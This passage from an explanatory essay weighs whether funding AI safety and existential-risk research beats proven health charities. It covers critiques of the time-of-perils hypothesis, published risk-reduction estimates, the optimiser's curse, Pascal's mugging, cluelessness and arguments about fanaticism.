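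### Reasons to expect the danger to pass

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares it to an adolescent who will acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this should happen or how it would reduce the risk by so much. Unity would help, because a country with 5% of the world's population has reason to care about only 5% of the people a catastrophe would kill. But if all countries acted as one, the stakes for the decision-maker would be at most twenty times larger. That is far short of a 2,000-fold fall in risk, and greater concern might not reduce the risk in proportion.

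An economic argument comes from a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Society divides its workers between producing consumer goods, *C*, and producing safety, *H*. Existential risk rises with one and falls with the other:

**risk = constant × C^ε ÷ H^β**

where ε and β measure how strongly each affects the risk. As people get richer, another unit of consumption adds less to their lives, while their lives become more valuable to them. A rational society will therefore move more and more of its workers into safety. If consumption doesn't increase risk much faster than safety work reduces it, the risk rises at first and later falls towards zero, quickly enough to leave a real chance of survival for billions of years.

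Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that it describes the main dangers. Consumption drives climate change, but the risks from AI and engineered viruses come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, but each country would rather let others pay for it, and longtermists themselves complain that the world spends far too little.

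Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two planets at once. But Ord estimates the total existential risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. A colony on Mars would probably not stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart would be much safer, but humanity is likely to need thousands of years to establish them, and the time of perils would already have lasted a long time by then.

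Another argument is that aligned AI would itself end the danger. Thorstad mentions this possibility but sets it aside as too complicated to settle in the same paper, which leaves a large gap for anyone who wants to apply his results to AI safety. A system capable of taking over the world could, if it had good aims, detect new viruses, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. The risk could then fall within decades, and research that made the system safe would help to reduce these other risks as well as preventing a takeover.

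Aligned AI would bring lasting safety only if the system, or the people who direct it, had enough power to prevent every later catastrophe. That much power could also support a permanent dictatorship. If many aligned systems served rival governments instead, the governments could still fight. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, observes that most of the existential risks we worry about today were unimaginable a hundred years ago. If progress keeps creating new dangers, removing the known ones may not lower the total risk for long, and a safe period would require continuing control over technologies that don't yet exist.

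### How low the risk must be

Tarsney asks how long an effect must last before it is worth more than helping people now. He compares spending $1 million on health programmes, which produces about 10,000 healthy years of life, with spending it on existential risk work, which raises the probability that humanity survives until 3022. For the second, he counts only the benefits after that date.

He deliberately uses a low figure for the change in probability. He assumes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for the next thousand years, it could raise its chances of surviving by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the probability by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

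The benefit then declines at a yearly rate *r*, the rate of events after which it no longer matters whether humanity survived until 3022. These events include a later catastrophe and the arrival of a different civilisation that would have taken humanity's place anyway. The chance that no such event has happened after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), so *r* works like a discount rate on the future, but it reflects uncertainty rather than impatience.

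If humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion healthy years of life each year, as it roughly does now, the expected benefit is about

**2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 billion ÷ r**

This exceeds 10,000 only if *r* is below about 0.000000012 per year, or 1 in 83 million, which is an extremely strict condition. Tarsney notes that the yearly chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth might be higher than that.

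The condition is much easier to meet if people settle space. In his other model, they spread in all directions from 3022 at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star they reach supports 300 million people. The number of stars grows with the cube of time, so a lower *r* makes the civilisation last longer and lets it grow much larger. Over much of the range, a tenfold fall in *r* makes the work about 10,000 times more valuable. The work beats the health programmes if *r* is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century.

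Thorstad finds the speed of expansion unrealistic. Settlers with plenty of room have little reason to leave, so he assumes each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before people move on to the next star, five light years away. The threshold then falls to 0.0000145 per year, or about 0.15% per century.

| Tarsney's comparison, with $1 million | Highest yearly rate at which the long-run work wins | Approximate rate per century |
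|---|---|---|
| Humanity stays on Earth | 0.000000012 | 0.00012% |
| Settlement at a tenth of the speed of light | 0.000135 | 1.3% |
| The same, with Thorstad's slower expansion | 0.0000145 | 0.15% |

All three thresholds depend on Tarsney's assumption that $1 million can achieve very little. In the running example, the same money lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million, 500,000 times as much as Tarsney assumes. If that gain lasted until 3022, the Earth-bound threshold would rise to 0.6% per year, or about 45% per century, and the research would easily have the higher expected value. The assumption about what money can do matters as much here as the assumption about later risk.

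### A small credence in a large, safe future

The thresholds apply to a funder who has settled on one value of *r*, but nobody knows the true value, and Tarsney argues that calculating with a single guess is a mistake. A funder might think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity will settle space and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is one in a million per year or lower. At that rate, work on existential risk is worth 47 million times as much as the health programmes. The funder gives this case only a one in a million chance, but it alone makes the work 47 times as valuable as the programmes. A wide range of guesses about the work's value can raise the average in this way even when most of them are low.

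*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar reply. It suggests a 10% chance that humanity could in principle reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that nothing else would destroy us before we got there. Together, these probabilities reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe by a factor of only 100. On the restricted estimate, 10¹² lives are still at stake, and the research in the running example saves 10 million people in expectation, 35 times as many as the charities do.

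The essay adds that a civilisation wouldn't need to last long if it were large enough. Thorstad's own figures support this. With a permanent risk of 20% per century, he still calculates that 4 × 10¹⁹ people could live in the Solar System, on the generous assumption that it is full from the start. If there were instead a 0.1% chance of people filling it in a thousand years' time, with the same risk throughout, the research would still save about 54 billion lives in expectation. It would save fewer than the charities only if settlement took more than about 6,400 years. A high and permanent risk therefore defeats the long-run calculation only if the future population stays fairly small.

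The same reply works against the demographic projections. If there is a 1% chance that the population will grow as large as its resources allow, the expected number of people falls by a factor of 100 at most. A future's probability has to shrink at least as fast as its size grows to offset that size, and the essay argues that we can't be certain it does. A commenter objects that in ordinary life the expected payoff often falls as the promised reward gets larger.

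Thorstad anticipates part of this reply. He accepts that readers may give "nontrivial" confidence to optimistic forecasts of population growth, but says this doesn't commit them to much confidence in a population near the physical limit, because many futures are possible between decline and a full Solar System. Similarly, he says that anyone who relies on a time of perils, after which risk falls by many orders of magnitude, has to explain what would cause the fall. The essay also invokes the possibility of infinite value, but Thorstad warns that very small chances of infinite value strengthen the worry about fanaticism.

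Thorstad is right that calling a probability nontrivial is not an argument for it. The essay gives no evidence for either of its 10% figures, and replacing both with 1% would cut the benefit by another factor of 100, to 100,000 lives. But a sceptic also needs to give a probability. On the restricted estimate, the research comes out ahead if survival has more than about a 1 in 3,500 chance of leading to a safe million years. Thorstad's criticism of the time of perils hypothesis shows that it is unproven, but not that the chance is lower than that. Someone could accept his criticism and still give the hypothesis a probability of several percent.

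Another commenter on the essay thinks the reply changes the longtermist claim. The original argument was that dangerous technology threatens a vast number of future people, so we should make it safer. The new one also requires that the same technology could remove nearly all other risks, and that there is at least a small chance of a vast population afterwards. People who doubt that superintelligence is possible have little reason to accept the new argument, and the commenter expects many funders to find it less attractive.

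It also changes where the expected value comes from. A funder might be 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century and give a 1% chance to a safe million years on Earth. The research then saves about 10.5 million lives in expectation, 10 million of which depend on the 1% chance. Since the money prevents a catastrophe in only 1 case in 100,000, the chance that it prevents one and secures that future is 1 in 10 million. For a funder who relies on a one in a billion chance of a Solar System with 10²⁷ people, the expected gain is 10 trillion lives, and the chance of securing them is 1 in 100 trillion. Tarsney admits that his own defence of longtermism succeeds "in a way that should make us slightly uneasy", because it may depend on even smaller probabilities. Later risks and falling birth rates don't defeat the long-run calculation, but they make it rely much more heavily on small probabilities.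 Whether such probabilities should decide the comparison is a separate question.

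## Checking estimates of very small changes in risk

The running example's risk reduction of 1 in 100,000 depends on Greaves and MacAskill's judgment that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk. Nobody can test that judgment, because a trial would require running this century several times, with and without the research. A funder can still compare it with other people's guesses and check it for errors common in such guesses.

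### Published guesses

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the risk of extinction from disease in three ways. First, they used the median answers from a conference survey, which were 0.05% for a natural pandemic before 2100 and 2% for an engineered one. Second, they started from an assessment of laboratory work on dangerous viruses and assumed that 1 in 10,000 of the pandemics such work might cause would be an existential catastrophe. Third, they extended the pattern of deaths in past wars and terrorist attacks to events that kill more than 5 billion people, and assumed that a tenth of these would end in extinction. Over a century, their highest estimate (2%) is more than 12,000 times their lowest (1.6 in a million).

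Millett and Snyder-Beattie had less evidence for the effect of spending. They started from the World Bank's suggestion that bringing the world's health systems up to minimal standards would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. They lowered this to 1% for existential risks, because someone who wanted to kill everyone would probably design a disease to overcome medical defences. That is a good reason to go below 20%, but it doesn't show that 1% is the right number. At their cost of $250 billion and a risk of 0.05%, saving a year of life costs $5, which is the figure Thorstad prints. A risk of 0.5% would give $0.50 instead. Allowing for a later extinction risk of 20% per century raises the cost per year of life from $5 to $10,000.

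Guesses about existential risk as a whole are more optimistic. *The case for reducing existential risks*, a 2017 essay by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that $100 billion would reduce the risk by over one percentage point, saving present lives for about $1,000 each. 80,000 Hours calls this "more of an informed guess". It also wouldn't be surprised if the next $1 billion saved present lives for under $100 each, which would require a reduction of at least 1 in 1,000. Greg Lewis was more cautious in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. Borrowing the 1% reduction from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, he supposed that $1 billion a year would remove 1% of a 1% risk, and arrived at about $300,000 per present life.

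In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, NunoSempere (2026) published an estimate, made some years earlier, of what it costs to reduce existential risk through AI safety research. He guesses that the whole field has so far lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. He then divides the field's cost by that reduction, assuming 300 to 10,000 people at $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years. The result is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, or hundredth of a percentage point. The lower price can't hold for long, because at that price $1 billion would remove 5.6 percentage points of risk, almost three times the most he thinks the field has achieved.

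The table converts each guess into the reduction that $1 billion would buy if every dollar achieved the same.

| Source | Risk | Reduction per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere | AI | 1 in 12,500 to 1 in 18 |
| 80,000 Hours, first $100 billion | All existential risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | AI | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lewis | All extinction risks | 1 in 770,000 |
| Jones, baseline | AI | 1 in 8 million |
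| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, survey | Pandemics | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 1.25 million |
| The same, other two models | Pandemics | 1 in 16 billion to 1 in 180 million |

AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* gives an even wider range, putting the yearly cost of lowering extinction risk by 0.01% at between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion.

All the AI figures in the table are above 1 in 350 million, the reduction at which the research matches the health charities if 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake. They fall on both sides of 1 in 29,000, the threshold when only present lives count. That they all exceed the lower threshold is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figures are guesses and some of them share assumptions. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, Lewis, and Greaves and MacAskill all use the same 1% relative reduction, and none of them has data that favors 1% over other values.

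Some figures are prices a funder would be willing to pay for a reduction in risk, rather than estimates of what the money achieves. NunoSempere reports that Open Philanthropy once valued saving the world at $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point (0.01 percentage points), apparently as the price at which such work would still beat global health. He compares this to headphones that are worth at least $6,000 to him but cost less than $500. Arithmetic errors also matter. He converts a Rethink Priorities figure, a 0.6% reduction for $8 billion to $20 billion, into $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, but the division gives $130 million to $330 million.

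### How the guesses go wrong

An estimated 1% chance that a research project will prevent an AI takeover can depend on several uncertain steps. The project has to produce a method that would prevent the takeover, the method has to be one that nobody else was about to find, and the company building the dangerous system has to use it. If the chances of these steps are 20%, 20% and 25%, they multiply to 1%. If each step is half as likely, the product is 0.125%. Splitting up an estimate can also make it too low, because people list the steps in one route to success and forget the other routes.

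How people average their guesses also matters. In NunoSempere's simulations, the average cost is $93.8 billion per basis point, which suggests that $1 billion lowers the risk by about 1 in 940,000. The average reduction per dollar in the same simulations suggests that $1 billion lowers it by 1.4 percentage points. The two estimates differ by a factor of almost 13,000. The average cost is so high because the research achieves almost nothing in a few simulated cases, which makes their cost per basis point enormous. A funder with a fixed budget who wants to know the expected benefit needs the average reduction per dollar.

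Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the complaint that their numbers are arbitrary, but reply that the numbers needed to defeat their argument are unreasonable. In their example, with 10¹⁴ future lives, an AI risk of 0.001% and a relative reduction of 0.001% in that risk, the research would save 10,000 people, compared with 286,000 for the charities. But a sceptic doesn't need numbers that low. With the same risk of 0.001%, the charities save more people at any relative reduction below about 0.03%. Those numbers are still very pessimistic, but they are harder to call unreasonable when nobody has measured either the risk or the reduction.

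### Adjusting a high estimate towards a prior

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued that funders shouldn't take estimates like these literally, even when they are unbiased. A funder already has some idea of how good projects usually are, which statisticians call a prior. A rough estimate that a project is extraordinarily good should move the funder only part of the way from the prior to the estimate, and the rougher the estimate, the smaller the move.

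On the restricted estimate of the future, the running example's research is 3,500 times as good as the charities. Since the errors here are factors of ten, it is easiest to work with logarithms, and 3,500 is about 10^3.54. Suppose a funder thinks that a typical speculative project is as good as the charities (10⁰), and that about two-thirds of such projects are between a tenth as good and ten times as good. This is a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Suppose also that the estimate of 3,500 has an error with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. If both follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the weight on the estimate is

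**prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance) = 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%**

The funder should therefore move a tenth of the way from 0 to 3.54, to 0.354. The adjusted middle estimate is 10^0.354, or about 2.3 times as good as the charities instead of 3,500 times. If the error were only one order of magnitude, the weight would be 50% and the adjusted estimate would be about 59 times as good.

The result depends on the prior, and it isn't obvious which projects the prior should describe. Most of the research's 3,500-fold lead comes from the number of future lives, which doesn't depend on how well anyone measured the project. A funder who accepts that number might adjust only the estimated risk reduction. If the prior is 1 in 10 million and is as reliable as the estimate of 1 in 100,000, the adjusted figure is 1 in a million. The research would then save an expected 100 million lives, about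 350 times as many as the charities. Karnofsky's method gives good reason to doubt the size of the lead, but it reverses the ranking only if the prior is both low and held with confidence.

Choosing among many projects makes the problem worse. In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described the optimiser's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate has usually been overestimated. Suppose that a funder compares 100 equally good projects, and each estimate has an independent error of one order of magnitude. The project with the highest estimate will typically seem about 300 times as good as it is. With 10 projects, the factor is about 35. This happens even if the funder isn't biased about any single project, because the funder chooses the project with the largest upward error.

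The curse favours projects with weak evidence, because their estimates vary the most. This is a reason to be suspicious when AI safety ranks far above asteroid detection, which has much better evidence. Adjusting every estimate towards a suitable prior before ranking them removes the curse. If this reduced the estimate for AI safety research by a factor of 300, the research would still be about 12 times as good as the charities on the restricted estimate, but an advantage based on present lives alone would easily disappear.

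### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about what happens when someone can raise the stakes at will. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, introduced it in 2007. In his version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our universe to kill a number of people too large to write in ordinary notation. In 2009, Bostrom turned the idea into a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him generously the next day.

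Suppose a mugger promises to repay Pascal many times over for his wallet, and Pascal, though he doesn't believe it, gives the promise a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. If the mugger offers 2,000 times what is in the wallet, handing it over has the higher expected value. If Pascal finds the larger promise less believable and lowers his probability to 1 in a million, the mugger offers two million times the contents. Once the mugger claims magical powers and offers extra days of happy life, his offers have no obvious upper limit. He can raise them just by talking, and Pascal loses the wallet unless his probability falls at least as fast as the offer grows.

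The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the probability of the mugger's claim should fall as fast as the number of lives at stake rises. If one person controls the fate of *N* others, only one of those *N* + 1 people is in control. A person with no other information should therefore put their chance of being that one at roughly 1 in *N*. Multiplying *N* lives by 1/*N* gives the same expected value for every *N*, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

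In the running example, this rule would remove the advantage of a long future. Suppose that the research has a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving the 8.2 billion people alive today, and that this chance is inversely proportional to the number of people at stake. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, the chance would be about 1 in 1.2 billion, and the research would still save only 82,000 people in expectation. If the chance fell more slowly, with the square root of the number of people, the research would save about 9 million in expectation, so a long future would keep some of its advantage.

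Yudkowsky later objected that for a large enough *N*, no evidence a human could see would overcome the penalty. Even if the mugger tore open the sky, Pascal would have to keep disbelieving him. The argument also covers only threats to people who might have been in Pascal's position. It doesn't cover a mugger who instead promises something valuable that contains no observers, or one immensely long life.

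A more direct objection in the case of AI is that whether a safety technique works depends on machines and engineers in this century, not on how many people are alive in the year 100,000. A funder can reasonably think very large futures are less likely and account for that in *L*, but also lowering *d* for the same reason counts the doubt twice. The mugger's victim has no evidence for the threat except the mugger's word, whereas a funder of safety research can examine the systems and the proposed techniques. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 can therefore draw on more evidence, even if it is a poor one.

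### Why uncertainty can raise the average

Karnofsky's adjustment makes uncertainty a reason to lower an estimate. Tarsney's defence of longtermism relies on the opposite effect, in which the largest possibilities dominate the average. Suppose a funder gives equal credence to 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ future lives. The middle on a logarithmic scale is 10¹⁴, but the average is

**(10¹³ + 10¹⁵) ÷ 2 = 5.05 × 10¹⁴**

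The research therefore saves about 5 billion lives in expectation, instead of the 1 billion that 10¹⁴ would give. With equal credence in 10¹² and 10¹⁶, it would save about 50 billion.

The same is true of the risk reduction. If it is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, the average is about 5 in 100,000. The research then saves about 414,000 people alive today, which is more than the charities save, although it would save fewer than them at the middle estimate of 1 in 100,000. But the effect is limited here, because the research can't remove more risk than there is. With a baseline of 0.1%, the reduction can't exceed 1 in 1,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie similarly argue that uncertainty about a very low baseline risk usually means the risk is higher, because we have less reason to trust that it is low.

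Even Karnofsky's adjustment has this problem. In the case above, the adjusted middle estimate was 2.3 times that of the charities, but the remaining uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. On the assumed bell curve, the average is about 25 times that of the charities. The prior already had an average of 14 times, though its middle estimate was 1. A funder who maximises expected value has to use these averages, which come mostly from the upper tail of a curve chosen for convenience.

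The shape of that tail can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose the future holds between 10¹⁴ and 10⁴⁵ lives, and each tenfold increase in the number of lives lowers the probability by a constant factor.

| Probability of each tenfold larger future, relative to the one before | Expected future lives |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5% | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10% | 2.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| 20% | 3.4 × 10²³ |

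If the factor is below 10%, the probability falls faster than the size grows, so the largest futures add little to the expected value. At exactly 10%, every order of magnitude adds the same amount. Above 10%, the largest futures dominate. Half of the total in the last row comes from a future of 10⁴⁵ lives, to which the funder gives a probability of less than 1 in 10²¹. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a factor of 5% from one of 20% across 31 orders of magnitude, yet the expected value is more than a billion times larger at 20%. Tarsney is right that a middle estimate understates the average, but the size of the correction usually depends on the funder's assumptions.

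### Research that might do harm

All these calculations assume that safety research lowers the risk, but it might raise it. NunoSempere notes that the rationality community, which was closely connected with early AI safety work, was involved in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the companies' success attracted less scrupulous imitators. Warnings that AI will be powerful can attract people who want that power. Research can also misdirect effort, for instance if a company releases a system too early because a technique made it look safe.

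Suppose that the research changes the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 whatever happens, but may change it in either direction. If *h* is the chance that it helps, the expected reduction is

**h × d − (1 − h) × d = (2h − 1) × d**

With a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of harming, only 2% of the original reduction remains, or 1 in 5 million.

| Chance that the research helps | Expected present lives saved | Expected lives saved, restricted estimate |
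|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82,000 | 1 billion |
| 75% | 41,000 | 500 million |
| 51% | 1,640 | 20 million |
| 50.01% | 16 | 200,000 |
| 49% | −1,640 | −20 million |

If the research has a 51% chance of helping rather than harming, saving a present life costs about $610,000, which makes it far less cost-effective than vitamin A when only present lives count. On the restricted estimate, it still saves 70 times as many people as the charities. If the chance is 49%, that benefit becomes 20 million expected deaths or lost lives. The long-run conclusion can therefore hold despite very large errors in the estimated size of the effect, but a small error in the probability that the research helps can reverse it.

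The harm may also differ in size from the help. Research with a 90% chance of reducing risk would have no net benefit if it had a 10% chance of increasing risk by nine times as much. NunoSempere suggests that funders could support only work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He admits that such work could still do harm by drawing attention to AI, but he thinks the world may already be paying so much attention that a little more makes no difference.

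### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think we may have no good way to judge whether an action makes the long-run future better or worse. Almost any action has consequences that last for centuries, because it affects who is born. In a 2016 article, Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance about these consequences. Someone choosing between two shops has no more reason to expect one choice to lead to a future tyrant than the other, so the possibilities cancel out. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Cluelessness is complex when there are substantial reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. For example, safety research might prevent an AI takeover or speed up the race that leads to one, and these reasons don't cancel out just because we can't measure them.

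Under complex cluelessness, a single probability such as 51% may be more precise than the evidence justifies. A funder could instead use every probability consistent with the evidence, such as a 45% to 60% chance that the research helps. On the restricted estimate, its expected effect ranges from 100 million lives lost to 200 million saved. If one option is better only when it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range, neither the research nor the charities are better, and the funder may choose either. Andreas Mogensen has argued that a rule of this kind, applied to the long-run effects of charity, does not support many of the rankings that effective altruists favour. The health charities also have unpredictable long-run effects, so a funder who cares about the whole future can't avoid this uncertainty by choosing vitamin A.

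Greaves and MacAskill reply that safety research is unlike a choice between shops, because its purpose is to make AI safer. They think it too pessimistic to claim that the research is no more likely to make AI safer than to make it less safe. They also doubt that any reasonable range of probabilities includes one on which AI safety work saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100, though they are less sure of this than that a single best estimate would be higher. The second reply concerns the size of the benefit and helps only if the range excludes net harm. That depends on the first reply, which is plausible for safety research as a whole but needs checking for each project.

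Unawareness is harder to represent, because it concerns possibilities nobody has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who could not have known the value of hastening the scientific revolution and might have tried to spread Christianity by force instead. We may be overlooking something equally important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a model can include a catch-all for everything the funder hasn't considered, and that a choice can be rational on the information available even if more information would change it.

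Critics can reply that the catch-all needs a value and that we have no basis for giving it one. In a 2025 essay series, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that unawareness leaves our estimates so imprecise that impartial concern for all consequences may not favour any action over another. That year, Sylvester Kollin and colleagues proposed "bracketing", which roughly means setting aside the effects one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. Bracketing would favour the charities for a funder who is clueless about the far future but confident about vitamin A. But it is hard to decide what to set aside, since a funder could also be fairly confident that a particular safety technique works.

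Ignorance might also be a reason to fund research. Greaves and MacAskill argue that even if no current project clearly improves the far future, research into which projects would could be worth more than the best health programme, provided that later funders act on the results. Millett and Snyder-Beattie likewise recommend studying the risks before spending large sums based on unreliable estimates. Research can settle questions such as whether companies adopt a safety technique, but it helps less with unawareness, because no study can show that an estimate leaves out nothing important.

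### A checklist for judging an estimate

- Convert the claim into an absolute risk reduction per $1 billion, and check whether it is above 1 in 29,000 (enough on present lives alone) or only above 1 in 350 million (enough on the restricted estimate). Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that a risk estimate often needs only to exceed some low value, so precision matters less when the margin is wide.
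- Trace each factor to its origin. A number that five people have copied from one guess is still one guess.
- Ask how many projects the funder compared before picking this one, and reduce the estimate accordingly.
- Remove the largest future from the calculation and see whether the ranking changes.
- Write down how the project could increase the risk, how likely that is and how large the increase would be.
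- Name a result that could appear within a few years and would lower the estimate.

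## Should a tiny probability of an enormous value decide?

A funder who has checked every estimate may still have to choose between charities that would almost certainly save about 286,000 lives and research with a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. On the restricted estimate of the future, the research has 3,500 times the expected value of the charities. Some philosophers think a large enough payoff should decide the choice, however small the chance of getting it. Others think some chances are too small to outweigh a guaranteed benefit, whatever the size of the payoff.

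### A test for dependence on tiny probabilities

The comparison involves three probabilities. The first is the baseline risk of catastrophe, which may be several per cent, though the running example uses 0.1%. The second is the absolute risk reduction, or how much one project lowers that risk, which is 1 in 100,000 in the example. The third is the chance that a vast future follows if humanity survives, which could be anything from near certainty to less than one in a billion. Multiplying the second by the third gives the chance that the money secures that future.

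We can test how far a comparison depends on tiny probabilities by listing each thing the research might secure, with the chance that this money makes the difference. We then delete the items one at a time, least likely first, until the charities have the higher expected value. The comparison depends on the probability of the last item deleted.

The table does this for a funder who thinks that if humanity avoids an AI catastrophe, it has a 50% chance of lasting another thousand years, a 1% chance of lasting a million years and a one in a billion chance of filling the Solar System.

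| What the money might secure | Lives | Chance that it does | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive today | 8.2 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 |
| Births in the next thousand years | 100 billion | 1 in 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Births in the rest of a million years | 10¹⁴ | 1 in 10 million | 10 million |
| A full Solar System | 10²⁷ | 1 in 100 trillion | 10 trillion |

Leaving out the Solar System row removes more than 99.999% of the expected benefit but doesn't change the ranking. If the million years are left out as well, the research still saves an expected 582,000 lives, compared with 286,000 for the charities. The charities save more only when the next thousand years are also left out, so this funder's choice depends on a chance of 1 in 200,000. If the funder gave humanity only a 20% chance of another thousand years, the top two rows would add up to 282,000 lives, just short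 of the charities' total, and the choice would depend on the 1 in 10 million chance.

A funder's choice depends on how much the money would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and that reduction can be tiny even if the catastrophe is likely. If an asteroid were certain to destroy the Earth, for example, a project to deflect it might still have only a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of working. A common reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging is that an AI catastrophe is quite likely, whereas the mugger's story is absurd. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that a particular project is likely to help.

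The baseline risk does limit how much the money can change. The reply succeeds for a funder who puts the baseline at 10% and the relative reduction at 1%, because the research is then expected to save more people alive today than the charities would, but it fails if the baseline is 0.1%.

### Whether it matters that many funders act together

A donor who gives $10,000 to the research in the running example lowers the risk by about 1 in 10 billion, if every dollar has the same effect. The full $1 billion would take 100,000 such donors. If each of them decides that 1 in 10 billion is too small to matter, nobody gives, and they pass up a reduction of 1 in 100,000 that they might have chosen as a group. It seems wrong for the decision to depend on how many people the money comes from.

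The philosopher Bradley Monton objects to gambling on tiny probabilities because each of us lives only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long enough series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to see a 1 in 10 billion chance succeed. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) replies that this argument works better for self-interest than for morality. How well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and if they all take such gambles often enough, some of the gambles will succeed. Wilkinson doesn't regard this reply as decisive.

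The reply works well for independent gambles. If 100,000 funders each took a separate 1 in 100,000 chance, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. Grants for AI safety are different because they all aim to prevent the same catastrophe. If the baseline risk is 0.1%, there is at least a 99.9% chance that all the safety funders in the world together make no difference to whether it happens. If the baseline is 10%, their joint effort could have up to a 10% chance of preventing it, which is not tiny.

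### What fanaticism claims

Fanaticism is a claim about all probabilities, however small. In Wilkinson's definition, it holds that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that

**a chance ε of V, with nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain**

Maximising expected value leads to fanaticism if value has no upper limit. A gamble with probability ε of producing value *V* is worth ε × *V*, which exceeds the alternative's value *v* whenever *V* is greater than *v* ÷ ε. For a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance to beat the charities' 286,000 lives, *V* must exceed 2.86 × 10¹⁰⁵ lives. If every extra good life adds the same value and there is no limit to how many there could be, some possible outcome exceeds that threshold.

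Fanaticism doesn't imply that any particular future is large enough to justify a particular gamble. Someone can also reject fanaticism and still fund the research, because they think a probability of 1 in 100,000 is large enough to count. The dispute matters most to a funder whose choice depends on the lower rows of the table.

### The chain of lotteries

Many people accept fanaticism only because it follows from expected value, but Wilkinson gives arguments for it that don't assume expected value. One of them, which he credits to Nick Beckstead, starts from the intuition that a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives is better than saving one life for certain. A lottery with 0.999999 times that probability seems better still if the number of lives saved is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. Each step lowers the probability by one part in a million and raises the payoff enormously. After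 about 11.5 million steps, the chance of saving anyone is below 1 in 100,000, and after about 41 million it is below 1 in 10¹⁸. If every step is an improvement, the last lottery is better than saving one life for certain.

The argument has two premises. The first is Transitivity, the principle that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The second, which Wilkinson calls Minimal Trade-Offs, is that there is some small proportional cut in probability that a large enough increase in the payoff can always offset, whatever the original payoff and probability.

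In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. He then offers 50,000 such trades in a row, each multiplying the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
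|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Someone who accepts every trade will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to value gambles has one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory ranks an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough payoff above any sure thing, which is very nearly what Wilkinson calls fanaticism. A timid theory permits someone to turn down a payoff, however large, to avoid a slight fall in probability. Under an intransitive theory, each trade is an improvement, but the last ticket is no better than the first.

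Timidity seems less sensible when the probabilities are ordinary. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a machine with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An upgrade would raise the number to 10,000, but in 1% of the cases where the original would have worked, the upgraded machine would save only 999. Almost anyone would accept the upgrade. Each further upgrade multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller one by one. After a thousand upgrades, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person who prefers the original machine must think that at least one of the upgrades was no improvement.

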